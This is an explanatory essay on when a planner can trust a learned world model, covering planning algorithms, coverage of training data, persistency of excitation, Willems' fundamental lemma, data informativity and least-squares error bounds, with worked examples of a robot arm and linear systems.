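# Training data coverage and when a planner can trust a learned world model

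## What a learned world model is and how a planner uses it

A world model predicts how an environment will change when an agent takes a given action. A learned world model bases its predictions on recorded experience, whereas a classical simulator follows equations written by an engineer. A planner uses the model's predictions to search for the actions, or the policy, with the best predicted outcome. Robots, game-playing programs and software agents use the two together to compare many courses of action before carrying one out in the world, where a mistake can waste time and money or damage equipment. The accuracy of the predictions depends on the recorded data, which cover some situations densely, others thinly and most not at all. A planner can still query the model about any of these situations.

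The idea of a world model predates deep learning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces one early version to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The term is now used more loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), it also covers video generators, learned simulators and models that produce actions along with predictions. Planning requires the narrower sense given in *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Without the action as an input, a model that only continues a video averages over whatever people or robots tended to do in the footage, as Zhu points out, so a planner cannot use it to compare actions.

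### A robot arm and a block

One example is a robot arm that has to push a wooden block across a table onto a painted mark. The *state* $s_t$ at step $t$ contains the information needed to predict what happens next: the position and angle of the block, the position of the arm's tip, and how fast both are moving. An *action* $a_t$ is a small command, such as moving the tip two centimetres to the left. A *reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$ scores each step. Here it is minus the distance from the block to the mark, so the best score is zero. (Many papers minimise costs instead; a cost is a reward with its sign flipped.) A *policy* is a rule that turns what the agent knows about the situation into an action or a probability for each action.

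The aim is a high total over the whole task. Researchers often *discount* later rewards, which means that they multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. The value of a policy is then the expected discounted sum:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps ahead is weighted about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. A planner that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, called its *horizon*, can omit discounting.

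The real table follows some transition rule, which Zhu writes as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t)$, where $w_t$ stands for random disturbances. Nobody knows $f$ exactly. The world model $\hat f$ is a stand-in for it, usually a neural network, and training fits it to $N$ recorded triples of state, action and next state by making the average squared error small:

$$\min_{\hat f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| \hat f(s_i, a_i) - s_i' \right\|^2$$

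Some models output a probability distribution over next states instead of a single guess. Training raises the probability they assign to the next state that actually occurred.

A robot seldom has direct access to the state, but it has a camera. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) passes each image through an encoder, a network that compresses the image into a list of numbers, and trains the world model to predict the list for the next image. The goal is also an image, and the planner tries to bring the predicted list close to the goal image's list.

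Getting the block to the mark takes many steps, so the planner needs a chain of predictions, called a *rollout*: $\hat s_1 = \hat f(s_0, a_0)$, then $\hat s_2 = \hat f(\hat s_1, a_1)$, and so on to the horizon. From the second step onwards, the model takes its own previous prediction as the input state, so any error in that prediction carries into the next one.

### One planning cycle

Suppose the planner looks ten commands ahead. It starts with a batch of candidate ten-command sequences, most of them poor. The model rolls out each candidate from the block's current position, and the planner scores each rollout, for instance by how far the block ends up from the mark. The planner then shifts its proposals towards the better candidates and repeats the rollouts and scoring for several rounds. This produces a single sequence, but the arm carries out only its first command. The camera then takes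 a new picture and the search starts again, using the other nine commands at most as a first guess for the next search.

Control engineers call this loop *model predictive control*. Replanning helps correct for prediction errors. If the block slid further than the model predicted, the next search starts from the block's actual position. Some systems reduce computation by executing several commands before planning again.

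Replanning does not fix every problem, because within each search the planner evaluates fixed action sequences and doesn't account for what the arm will observe along the way. Murphy (2024) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves up or down, twice. If it first moves up, it lands at random in one of two states, and whether it should then move up or down depends on the state. The correct second move earns a reward of 30 and the wrong one earns nothing. If the agent first moves down, it gets 20 for certain. Either fixed plan that starts with "up" has an expected reward of 15, so the planner moves down and gets 20. An agent that moved up, observed its state, and then chose its second move would get 30 every time.

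### Three ways to search

A sequence of ten commands with two coordinates each has twenty dimensions, which allows far too many combinations to try them all. The crudest search, random shooting, draws sequences at random and keeps the best one. Three better methods are common in work on learned models.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) keeps a Gaussian distribution over whole action sequences. In each round, it draws $N$ sequences from the distribution, rolls them out in the model, keeps the $K$ with the lowest predicted cost (the elites), and refits the mean and variance to them. The distribution gradually narrows around sequences that do well in the model. As *Bilinear World Models* (2026) points out, CEM treats the model as a black box, since it uses the costs of the rollouts but not their derivatives.

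Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) comes from Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*. It keeps one current plan $u$ and makes $K$ noisy copies of it, adding noise $\epsilon_t^{(k)}$ to command $t$ of copy $k$. It discards none of them. In the notation of *Sampling at Scale* (2026), a copy whose rollout costs $J^{(k)}$ gets a weight $w_k$, and the plan moves by the weighted average of the noise:

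$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-\alpha J^{(k)})}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} \exp(-\alpha J^{(r)})}, \qquad u_t \leftarrow u_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \epsilon_t^{(k)}$$

A large $\alpha$ gives nearly all the weight to the rollout with the lowest cost, while a small $\alpha$ spreads the weight more evenly across the rollouts. After executing the first command, the planner shifts the plan forward by one step and starts the next search from it.

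Because a neural network is differentiable, a planner can improve its actions by gradient descent. It works backwards through the whole rollout to compute how the final cost $L$ would change with each command, then adjusts every command slightly to reduce that cost: $a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta\, \partial L / \partial a_t$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. This saves many samples, but it also makes the search depend on the model's gradients. Agrawal and colleagues observe that training on next-state predictions gives no particular reason to expect those gradients to be well behaved.

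All of these planners query the model many times per decision. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), CEM and MPPI each use 9,000 rollouts per decision, and a gradient method uses 3,000 rollouts plus 3,000 backward passes. This becomes impractical with a big model. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a task similar to the arm and block example, in which a legged robot pushes a cube. Even with a single round of CEM per action, running 128 rollouts in real time took at least 16 H200 graphics processors. A common alternative is to train a policy inside the model beforehand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites the Dreamer family of agents, which train on imagined rollouts and then act without any search. Their behaviour depends just as heavily on the quality of the model.

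In their basic form, all of these search methods use only the model's predictions and the score, without using the training data directly.

### Who chose the recorded actions

The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in those data, such as a person with a joystick, a hand-written script or an earlier controller. If a skilled operator chose them, the data might contain thousands of clean pushes against the flat faces of the block and hardly any against its corners.

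New trials are often too expensive or dangerous to run, for example in healthcare and driving, so the model has to learn from a fixed set of recordings. Researchers call this *offline* learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) says the older terms "batch" and "off-policy" cause confusion because algorithms under either name may still collect new data while learning.

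In other projects the arm can go back to the table, try the plans that the model recommends and add the results to the data. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how control engineers do this by hand. They fit a model, test the resulting controller on the real system and, if it performs poorly, collect more data where the model needs improvement. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an online learner creates its own coverage by exploring, while an offline learner cannot improve the coverage it gets from the behaviour policy.

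A growing dataset is not necessarily a broad one. In *system identification*, where engineers fit models to recorded behaviour, the textbook approach is to design the inputs in advance so that they cover the whole space of states and actions. A reinforcement learner instead gathers its data while pursuing a task. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this data clusters along the paths to the goal and leaves most of the space unexplored.

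More data also reduce only one of two kinds of uncertainty. If the block is pushed twice from the same spot with the same command, it will stop in slightly different places because of dust, vibration and everything else the state leaves out. This randomness in the world is the $w_t$ of the transition rule. A million repetitions would measure the scatter very precisely but would not shrink it. The other kind, *epistemic uncertainty*, comes from missing data. For example, the data contain no pushes against a corner, so they give no evidence of how the block will respond there, even if its response is perfectly regular. A few dozen corner pushes might remove most of this uncertainty.

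The two are easy to confuse. A network that predicts a mean and a spread for the next state learns the spread from the scatter in its recordings. It has no recordings from the untried corner, so the spread it predicts there is as much a guess as the mean. A planner that treats a narrow predicted spread as a sign of safety may be relying on a prediction that no data supports.

### Why a low average error does not settle the matter

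Researchers usually test a learned model by training it on part of the data and measuring its average error on the held-out part. The held-out pushes come from the same behaviour policy as the training pushes, so a low error only suggests that the model is accurate for pushes like these. The planner chooses its own pushes, which may differ from the recorded ones.

Suppose that 99 of every 100 recorded pushes meet a face of the block and one meets a corner, and that the model's error is 1 millimetre on faces and 50 millimetres on corners. The average held-out error is low, at $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 50$, or about 1.5 millimetres, but a plan that turns the block by pushing its corners has a 50-millimetre error at every such push. If the operator had never touched a corner, the average would have been 1 millimetre, however wrong the model was about corners.

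The distribution of states and actions that a policy visits is its *occupancy*. Write $e(s,a)$ for the model's error at one state and action, $d_b$ for the distribution of the recorded data and $d_\pi$ for the occupancy of the plan or policy under consideration. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_b}[e(s,a)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}[e(s,a)]$$

are different quantities. The held-out test estimates the first, while the reliability of the plan turns on the second. This is how a model can make small errors in training and still yield a poor controller, as Ross and Bagnell explain: the new policy leads to states that the data-collecting policy rarely reached. The gap opens before any optimisation has taken place. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) notes that a planner has no knowledge of which actions tended to follow a given state in the data, so even its first candidates come from some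 other distribution. Refinement can carry the search further away, and it favours actions that the model wrongly predicts will do well, which is the problem of *model exploitation*.

A one-step test also overstates how accurate the model will be in a rollout, because the test starts every prediction from a true recorded state. In a rollout, each prediction after the first starts from the model's own output.

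Even on identical pushes, average error doesn't measure what the planner needs. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* that training rewards agreement with observed futures, while planning requires the right relative outcomes across alternative actions from the same start. Suppose the mark is at 20 centimetres, and push A would really bring the block to 17 and push B to 16. If a model predicts 14 for A and 13 for B, it is off by 3 centimetres both times, but the planner still correctly picks A. If a model predicts 16.4 and 16.6, it is off by only 0.6 both times, but the planner picks B. Equal errors on both pushes can also mislead the planner. If the first model had overshot both by 6 centimetres, it would have predicted 23 and 22, and B would have looked closer.

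Lambert and colleagues named the general problem *objective mismatch*. Training optimises the model's fit to recorded transitions, while the planner optimises reward, and a better fit does not guarantee a higher reward. Held-out error can still reveal that a model has failed to learn its own data, but it is an unreliable way to choose between models for long-horizon planning, as *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) concludes for a navigation task.

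### Excitation and coverage

A better check would determine which predictions the data can support. Control engineers use the term *excitation* for the variation in recorded inputs and states that lets the data distinguish one possible system from another. If an operator always moved the tip diagonally, one centimetre to the right for every centimetre forward, the recordings could not separate the effect of moving right from the effect of moving forward. More pushes of the same kind would not help, because any two effects with the correct sum would fit the data equally well. Engineers call their formal test of whether inputs are varied enough for a stated purpose *persistency of excitation*.

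Reinforcement-learning researchers use *coverage* to mean how well the data represent the states and actions that a given plan or policy would visit. *A Tutorial* (2025) illustrates poor coverage with a cloud of points gathered along a line, much like the diagonal pushes. Coverage depends on the plan, so the skilled operator's recordings cover a plan made of face pushes well but one made of corner pushes badly. A *coverage coefficient* quantifies this difference. The tutorial distinguishes the requirement that data cover every possible policy, which real data sets rarely meet, from the weaker requirement that they cover one policy of interest.

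Excitation is most useful when the engineer knows the form of the system. If the block's movement is proportional to the command, a few small, varied pushes are enough to determine the proportions, and the model can then predict the effect of larger pushes than any recorded. Ross and Bagnell object that such guarantees depend on the strong assumption that the true system belongs to the class of models under consideration. A block that tips over under a hard push violates this assumption, and gentle pushes don't reveal the tipping. Arguments from coverage can assume less about the system's form, but they require recordings from the places where the plan will go.

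## What the inputs must do for the data to identify a system

Take a system simpler than the arm and the block, with a single number as its state and a single number as its action. Control engineers call the action an *input* and write $u$ for it, with $x$ for the state. Suppose the true rule is

$$x' = 1.0\,x + 0.5\,u + w$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $w$ is a little random noise. Nothing in this system pulls $x$ back to zero, so its owner installed a controller that applies $u = -0.8x$. All the recordings come from that controller at work. An engineer who knows the form $x' = ax + bu$, but not the two numbers, now tries to fit $a$ and $b$.

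Under the old controller, $x' = (a - 0.8b)\,x + w$. In the recordings, the state shrinks to 0.6 of its size at each step, apart from the noise, so they establish only that $a - 0.8b = 0.6$. The true pair $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ satisfies this equation, but so do $(0.68,\ 0.1)$ and $(0.6,\ 0)$, and with the last pair the input has no effect. As with the diagonal pushes, neither more recordings of the same kind nor a held-out test would distinguish between these pairs.

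Suppose the fit returns $a = 0.68$ and $b = 0.1$. To bring the state to zero in one step, a planner solves $0.68x + 0.1u = 0$ and picks $u = -6.8x$. The model understates the effect of the input by a factor of five, so this input is far too large, and the real next state is $1.0x - 3.4x = -2.4x$. From 1, the state goes to −2.4, then 5.76, then −13.8, and after ten steps its size is above 6,000. Replanning at every step does not prevent this, because each new search uses the same wrong $b$.

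The real state diverges for every fitted $b$ between 0 and about 0.19, because the same planner multiplies it by $0.6 - 0.3/b$ at each step.

This happens because the feedback made the input follow the state exactly, so the input never varied independently of it in the data. If the controller had applied $u = -0.4x$ part of the time, the recordings would also have given $a - 0.4b = 0.8$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $b = 0.5$, and then $a = 1$.

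### Rank tests for states and inputs

There is a general test for this failure. Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, consider a linear system with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)$, recorded without noise. They put the recorded states, except the last, side by side in a matrix $X_-$ and the inputs in a matrix $U_-$. The data determine $A$ and $B$ uniquely if and only if

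$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix} X_- \\ U_- \end{bmatrix} = n + m$$

The example needs a rank of 2. Its second row is −0.8 times its first, so the rank is 1.

This test requires the recorded states, which don't exist until the experiment is over. An engineer planning an experiment controls only the inputs, and needs a condition on those alone. Persistency of excitation is that condition. It uses the *Hankel matrix* of depth $K$, whose first column holds inputs 1 to $K$, whose second column holds inputs 2 to $K+1$, and so on to the end of the recording. An input sequence is persistently exciting of order $K$ if this matrix has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. For the five inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and for the five inputs 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, the matrices of depth 3 are

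$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The single pulse gives three independent rows and is persistently exciting of order 3. The alternating sequence changes at every step, but each input is the previous one with the sign flipped, so the sequence's matrix has rank 1. Full row rank rules out any such fixed linear relation among $K$ consecutive inputs.

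In *A note on input signal generators*, Yang and Lee (2026) explain that each distinct frequency in a sum of sine waves adds two to the signal's order. They also show that inputs drawn independently from a uniform distribution have, with probability one, the highest order that the sequence's length permits.

The one-state system needs order 2, which takes at least three inputs. If the inputs are 0, 1, 0 and the state starts at zero, then without noise the states are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5. The input of 1 moves the state from 0 to 0.5, which gives $b = 0.5$. On the last step the input is zero and the state stays at 0.5, which gives $a = 1$. If the experiment had stopped after two steps, any value of $a$ would have fit the data.

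### Willems' fundamental lemma

Jan Willems and three co-authors proved in 2005 that a rich enough input does more than determine $A$ and $B$. Their result, now known as Willems' fundamental lemma, applies to *controllable* linear systems, in which some sequence of inputs can steer the state from anywhere to anywhere. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, state it in the following form. Let $y$ be the measured output, and suppose the recorded input is persistently exciting of order $n + L$. Then a sequence of $L$ inputs $\bar u$ and $L$ outputs $\bar y$ is a possible trajectory of the system if and only if

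$$\begin{bmatrix} \bar u \\ \bar y \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} H_L(u) \\ H_L(y) \end{bmatrix} g$$

for some list of weights $g$, where $H_L$ is the Hankel matrix of depth $L$. In other words, cut one recording into all its overlapping windows of length $L$. Weighted sums of those windows produce every trajectory of that length and nothing else.

The required order is $n+L$ because the input can be chosen freely at each of the $L$ steps in the window, and the starting state has to vary in all $n$ directions across the recording. The recording therefore needs at least $(n+L)(m+1) - 1$ steps. For a system with four states and two inputs and a planner that looks ten steps ahead, the minimum is 41 steps. A recording of that length can determine every ten-step trajectory of the system, including ones much larger than any the engineer recorded.

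A planner can use this directly, with the matrix of recorded windows in place of a learned world model. Yu, Talebi and colleagues (2021) discuss this method, called *data-enabled predictive control*, in *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control*. The planner searches over the weights $g$, requiring the first part of the combined window to match the most recent measurements, which determines the current state. It optimises the rest of the window.

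The lemma assumes noise-free data. If the inputs come from a list fixed in advance, noise mainly makes the result less precise. Under feedback, it can have a worse effect and let a useless recording pass the Hankel test. Suppose noise nudges the states of the opening example to 1, 0.7 and 0.4. The old controller then applies −0.8, −0.56 and −0.32. The Hankel matrix of depth 2 for these inputs has independent rows, so the inputs are persistently exciting of order 2, as the lemma requires for $n = 1$ and $L = 1$. But the noise changed the inputs only through the state, so every input is still −0.8 times the state and the data still cannot separate $a$ from $b$. Data from a running controller should therefore be checked with the test on states and inputs together.

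The rank test gives only a yes or a no. Adding a wobble of one part in a million to the old controller would raise the rank to 2, but noise would drown out whatever the wobble revealed. *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the rank condition with a lower bound on $H_K(u)H_K(u)^\top$, which measures how strongly the inputs excite each direction. The size of the model's error depends on that strength.

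### How much excitation is necessary

For a given system, the lemma's condition is often stronger than necessary. Shakouri and colleagues describe a two-state system in which the inputs 1, 0, 0 are enough to determine every possible one-step input-output pair, from any starting state. The lemma would require persistent excitation of order 3, which takes at least five inputs.

An engineer designing an experiment doesn't know which system is being tested. Shakouri and colleagues call an input *universal* if it yields sufficient data for every controllable system and every starting state, and they prove that an input is universal if and only if it is persistently exciting of order $n + L$. In their proof, they show that if the order is too low, the inputs obey a fixed linear relation. They use that relation to construct a controllable system and a starting state for which some combination of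 the states equals a fixed combination of the inputs throughout the recording. This is the same defect as in the feedback example, but it arises without feedback. When the order is too low, almost every controllable system with a single input has a starting state that produces this defect.

An experiment would practically never begin in such a state, according to Yang and Lee, who study systems with one input and one output. They describe the input as the output of a *signal generator*, a small linear system running by itself, whose number of states typically matches the order of excitation. To recover the full behaviour of a system with $n$ states, the lemma requires a generator with $2n + 1$ states and a recording of $4n + 1$ steps. Yang and Lee show that $n + 1$ generator states and $3n + 1$ steps suffice for almost all systems and starting states. With ten states, that is 31 steps instead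 of 41. The exceptions have measure zero, so a random start avoids them. If the start is close to an exception, however, the rows of the data matrix are nearly dependent, and modest noise can make them indistinguishable from dependent rows.

Known structure can reduce the required order much further. Yu and colleagues lower it from $n + L$ to $\delta + L$, where $\delta$ is the degree of the minimal polynomial of $A$, the lowest-degree polynomial that gives zero when applied to the matrix. This doesn't help for a general unknown matrix, because $\delta$ may equal $n$. For a fleet of ten identical robots with four states each, $n$ is 40 but $\delta$ is at most 4.

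Vaguer prior knowledge relaxes the requirements on the input less, and sometimes not at all. In *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification*, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2026) consider prior knowledge that leaves an *open* set of candidate systems, meaning that any slight change to a candidate gives another candidate. An example is knowing that $b$ lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. For noise-free systems with one input, they prove that a universal input must still be persistently exciting of order $n + 1$, the same as without the knowledge. With several inputs, a shorter experiment is sometimes enough, and they give a one-state, two-input example that needs four steps instead of five. When there is noise, they show that exact identification is possible only if the candidates are separated from one another by some minimum gap.

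Guaranteeing identification requires controllability. If a state variable starts at zero and the input cannot influence it, it may stay at zero throughout the recording, so the data contain nothing about how it would behave at other values. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel prove in *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025) that if an open set of candidate systems includes even one uncontrollable system, no input guarantees identification.

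### Data that are sufficient for one purpose

A planner may not need exact identification. Suppose the engineer in the opening example knows that $b$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Many models satisfy both this and $a - 0.8b = 0.6$, but a planner using any of them multiplies the real state by a factor between −0.15 and 0.1, which brings it close to zero in one step.

Van Waarde and colleagues built a theory around this observation in their 2019 paper. They consider the set of all systems that could have produced the data, rather than asking whether the data single out one system. The data are *informative* for a purpose if a single controller achieves that purpose on every system in the set.

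The data are enough to design a stabilising controller only if the same controller works for every system that fits them. In one of their examples, the system is $x' = ax + bu$ and the data consist of a single step from $x = 0$ with $u = 1$, which ends at $x' = 1$. This shows that $b = 1$ but doesn't determine $a$. If $a = 1$, a controller $u = Fx$ stabilises the system (brings the state to zero over time) only if $F$ is between −2 and 0. If $a = -1$, $F$ must be between 0 and 2. No single $F$ works in both cases, and the engineer cannot tell from the data which case applies.

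With slightly better data, stabilisation can succeed where identification fails. Van Waarde and colleagues take an unstable system with two states and one input and record just two steps, too few to determine its six unknown numbers. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two state variables, the consistent systems form an infinite family:

$$x_1' = 1.5x_1 + u + p\,(x_1 + 0.5x_2 + u)$$

$$x_2' = x_1 + 0.5x_2 + q\,(x_1 + 0.5x_2 + u)$$

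Here $p$ and $q$ can be any real numbers. Now apply $u = -x_1 - 0.5x_2$. The expression in brackets becomes zero, and the unknowns cancel:

$$x_1' = 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2, \qquad x_2' = x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The state goes to zero from any starting point under these equations, so the controller works on the true system, whichever member of the family that is.

The cancellation follows from how Van Waarde and colleagues construct the controller. They look for weights that combine the recorded states into each unit vector. Because the system is linear, applying the same weights to the recorded inputs gives the controller's response to that state, and applying them to the recorded next states gives the state that follows. Every prediction the controller relies on is therefore a weighted sum of recorded steps. If some choice of weights makes the predicted state go to zero over time, the data are informative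 for stabilisation. Van Waarde and colleagues also prove the converse, so any controller that the data can certify has this form.

In a noise-free version of the opening example, the theorem certifies only the controller that produced the data, because every weighted sum of the recorded steps has $u = -0.8x$. That controller shrinks the state by 40 per cent per step. The best choice, $u = -2x$, would bring the state to zero in one step, but the recordings could not have justified it.

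A planner usually looks for the best controller, which requires more of the data than finding a stabilising one. The standard version of the problem is the *linear quadratic regulator*, which minimises a sum of squared states and inputs over time. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) reviews the proof that data informative for this problem must also identify the system, except in a degenerate case where applying no input at all is optimal. The difference from stabilisation makes sense, since calling a controller optimal means comparing it with all the alternatives, including ones that nobody tried.

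Other goals fall in between. In *model reference adaptive control*, a controller adjusts its own gains while running until the system behaves like a chosen reference model. Existing excitation conditions for the gains to converge all imply that the data identify the system. *Bridging Model Reference Adaptive Control and Data Informativity* (Wang, Baldi and van Waarde, 2025) proves that convergence does not require identifying the system, and its method adds an exciting signal for only a finite number of steps. Much of this theory assumes exact measurements, but real sensors distort the recorded data. *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation* (Sasahara, 2025) addresses this case.

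### Why the guarantees fail for nonlinear systems

Predicting the effect of hard pushes from gentle ones relies on linearity, which requires that doubling the state and the input doubles the next state. Suppose the motor in the opening example saturates, so that any input larger than 1 in size has the same effect as an input of size 1 in the same direction. An engineer records thousands of steps with $x$ anywhere between −10 and 10 and random inputs of size at most 1. The data pass every rank test, and the fit correctly returns $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. From $x = 10$, the planner then picks $u = -20$ because the model predicts that this will bring the state to zero, but the real state goes to 9.5. More varied data within the recorded range could not have exposed the error, because the saturating and linear systems behave identically there.

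Extensions of the fundamental lemma avoid this by assuming some other structure. *Affine* systems add a constant push to the linear rule, like gravity on a tilted table, and *From Time Series to Affine Systems* (2025) gives an excitation condition for them. *Data-Driven Control in Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2026) extends the lemma to systems whose state is a function, such as the temperature along a metal bar, but the dynamics must still be linear. For nonlinear systems, a common approach is to assume that the true rule is a weighted sum of known *basis functions*. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists such functions among the prior knowledge that several methods require.

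With the right basis functions, a model can in principle extrapolate beyond its data. If the rule is $x' = ax + bu + cx^3$, the data determine all three coefficients once the recorded values of $x$, $u$ and $x^3$ are linearly independent. In practice, the recordings must also include values of $x$ large enough to reveal the cubic term. If $c = 0.05$ and the recordings keep $x$ within 0.1 of zero, that term never exceeds 0.00005, and ordinary noise hides it. At $x = 3$ the same term is 1.35. The basis can also be wrong. For example, no choice of $c$ lets this rule describe a saturating motor. A good fit can then be misleading, and Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian regression, which estimates its own uncertainty, becomes overconfident in that case.

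A neural network has no short list of basis functions, so engineers sometimes add a weaker assumption, a *Lipschitz* bound, which limits how fast a function can change. In the motor example, if the model's error changes by at most 0.5 per unit of input, its prediction for $u = -1.2$, just outside the recorded range, can be wrong by at most 0.1. For $u = -20$, the same bound allows an error of 9.5, which is exactly the error the planner made.

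## How excitation sets the size and direction of model error

Noisy recordings leave some error in a fitted model even if they pass every rank test. For a linear model, an exact formula for the error shows how much comes from noise and how much from weak excitation.

### Splitting the least-squares error

Put the state and input at each step into one list of *features*, $\phi_t = (x_t, u_t)$, and write the system as $x_{t+1} = \theta\phi_t + w_t$. Here $\theta$ holds the unknown numbers, which in the feedback example are $a$ and $b$. The estimate with the smallest squared prediction error on the recordings is

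$$\hat\theta = \Big(\sum_t x_{t+1}\phi_t^\top\Big)V^{-1}, \qquad V = \sum_t \phi_t\phi_t^\top$$

The matrix $V$ is the covariance matrix of the recorded features multiplied by the number of steps $T$, if the features average zero. Now substitute $\theta\phi_t + w_t$ for $x_{t+1}$. The first part gives back $\theta$ exactly, and the rest is the error:

$$\hat\theta - \theta = \Big[\Big(\sum_t w_t\phi_t^\top\Big)V^{-1/2}\Big]\,V^{-1/2}$$

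*A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification* (Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on this split. The factor in square brackets is the noise term. Larger recorded states increase the sum but shrink $V^{-1/2}$ in proportion, so the noise term barely depends on how strongly the system was excited. The last factor, $V^{-1/2}$, is the excitation term, and it largely determines how fast the error falls. Four times as much data of the same kind makes $V$ four times larger and halves the error. Under pure feedback, $V$ has a zero eigenvalue and therefore no inverse, so the formula does not apply.

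### The confidence ellipsoid

A bound on the noise term also limits where the true parameters can be. For a system with one state variable, with high probability,

$$(\hat\theta - \theta)\,V\,(\hat\theta - \theta)^\top \le r$$

Engineers usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $V$ so that it always has an inverse, and from here on $V$ means this regularized version. The number $r$ grows with the noise variance and only logarithmically with the amount of data. The parameters that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate. Its axes follow the eigenvectors of $V$, and an axis with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has half-length $\sqrt{r/\lambda}$, so the ellipsoid is long in the directions that the data barely excited. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) explains that an engineer can compute all of this from the recordings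 except the noise variance.

A planner needs to know how wrong a prediction could be. At features $\phi$ the prediction is off by $(\hat\theta - \theta)\phi$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|(\hat\theta - \theta)\phi| \le \sqrt{r}\,\sqrt{\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi}$$

The quantity $\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi$ is small when the recordings contain a lot of movement in the direction of $\phi$. Because a linear model extrapolates, the quantity can stay small even for a state and input much larger than any recorded, if they lie in a well-excited direction. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning measure coverage for linear models with a closely related ratio. Neural networks have no exact equivalent, so their users rely on learned signals of uncertainty.

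### A test signal in the feedback loop

Suppose the engineer in the feedback example adds a small random test signal $e$ to the old controller, so that $u = -0.8x + e$. The system becomes

$$x' = (a - 0.8b)\,x + b\,e + w$$

The signal $e$ is independent of the state, so its effect on the next state reveals $b$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the signal has standard deviation $s$, the standard error of $b$ is about

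$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{T}}$$

With noise of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, a signal of 0.01 gives a standard error of about 0.1, which is a fifth of the true value of $b$. A signal of 0.1 reduces the standard error to about 0.01. The engineer would need a million steps to match that with the weaker signal.

The combination $a - 0.8b$ has a standard error of about 0.008 even with the weak signal, since the noise alone keeps the state moving. The ellipse is therefore long and thin. If the estimate of $b$ is 0.1 too high, the estimate of $a$ will be about 0.08 too high, and the two errors nearly cancel as long as the input stays close to $-0.8x$.

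The errors don't cancel for other inputs. At $x = 1$, the model's prediction has a standard error of 0.008 for the old input, $u = -0.8$, and 0.12 for $u = -2$, which would bring the state to zero. The stronger signal reduces the standard error for $u = -2$ to 0.014 and leaves the one for $u = -0.8$ almost unchanged.

Testing on held-out data from the same controller and signal would not reveal this difference. On such data, parameter error adds about $2\sigma^2/T$ to the average squared prediction error, whatever the size of the signal. Here that is 0.000002, compared with 0.01 from the noise. A weaker signal makes the error in $b$ larger but makes the held-out data less sensitive to $b$, and the two effects cancel.

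The stronger signal disturbs the system while it runs, raising the standard deviation of the state from 0.125 to 0.140.

### Learning from one long trajectory

The standard error above is an approximation for long recordings. A guarantee for a finite recording is harder to prove, because each state depends on earlier noise, so the rows of data are not independent.

An older approach to bounding model error relies on *mixing*, which is how quickly a system's state stops depending on its past states. If states a hundred steps apart are nearly independent, then 10,000 steps count as roughly 100 independent samples. These bounds get worse as the system mixes more slowly, but *Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) showed that linear systems that mix more slowly are easier to estimate.

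For the system $x' = ax + w$, which has no input and is driven only by the noise $w$, the standard error of the estimate of $a$ from a long recording of $T$ steps is about $\sqrt{(1 - a^2)/T}$. After 10,000 steps it is 0.0095 for $a = 0.3$ but only 0.0014 for $a = 0.99$. The slower system, with $a = 0.99$, accumulates noise from many past steps, so its states are about seven times larger, while the new noise that obscures each transition is the same size in both systems.

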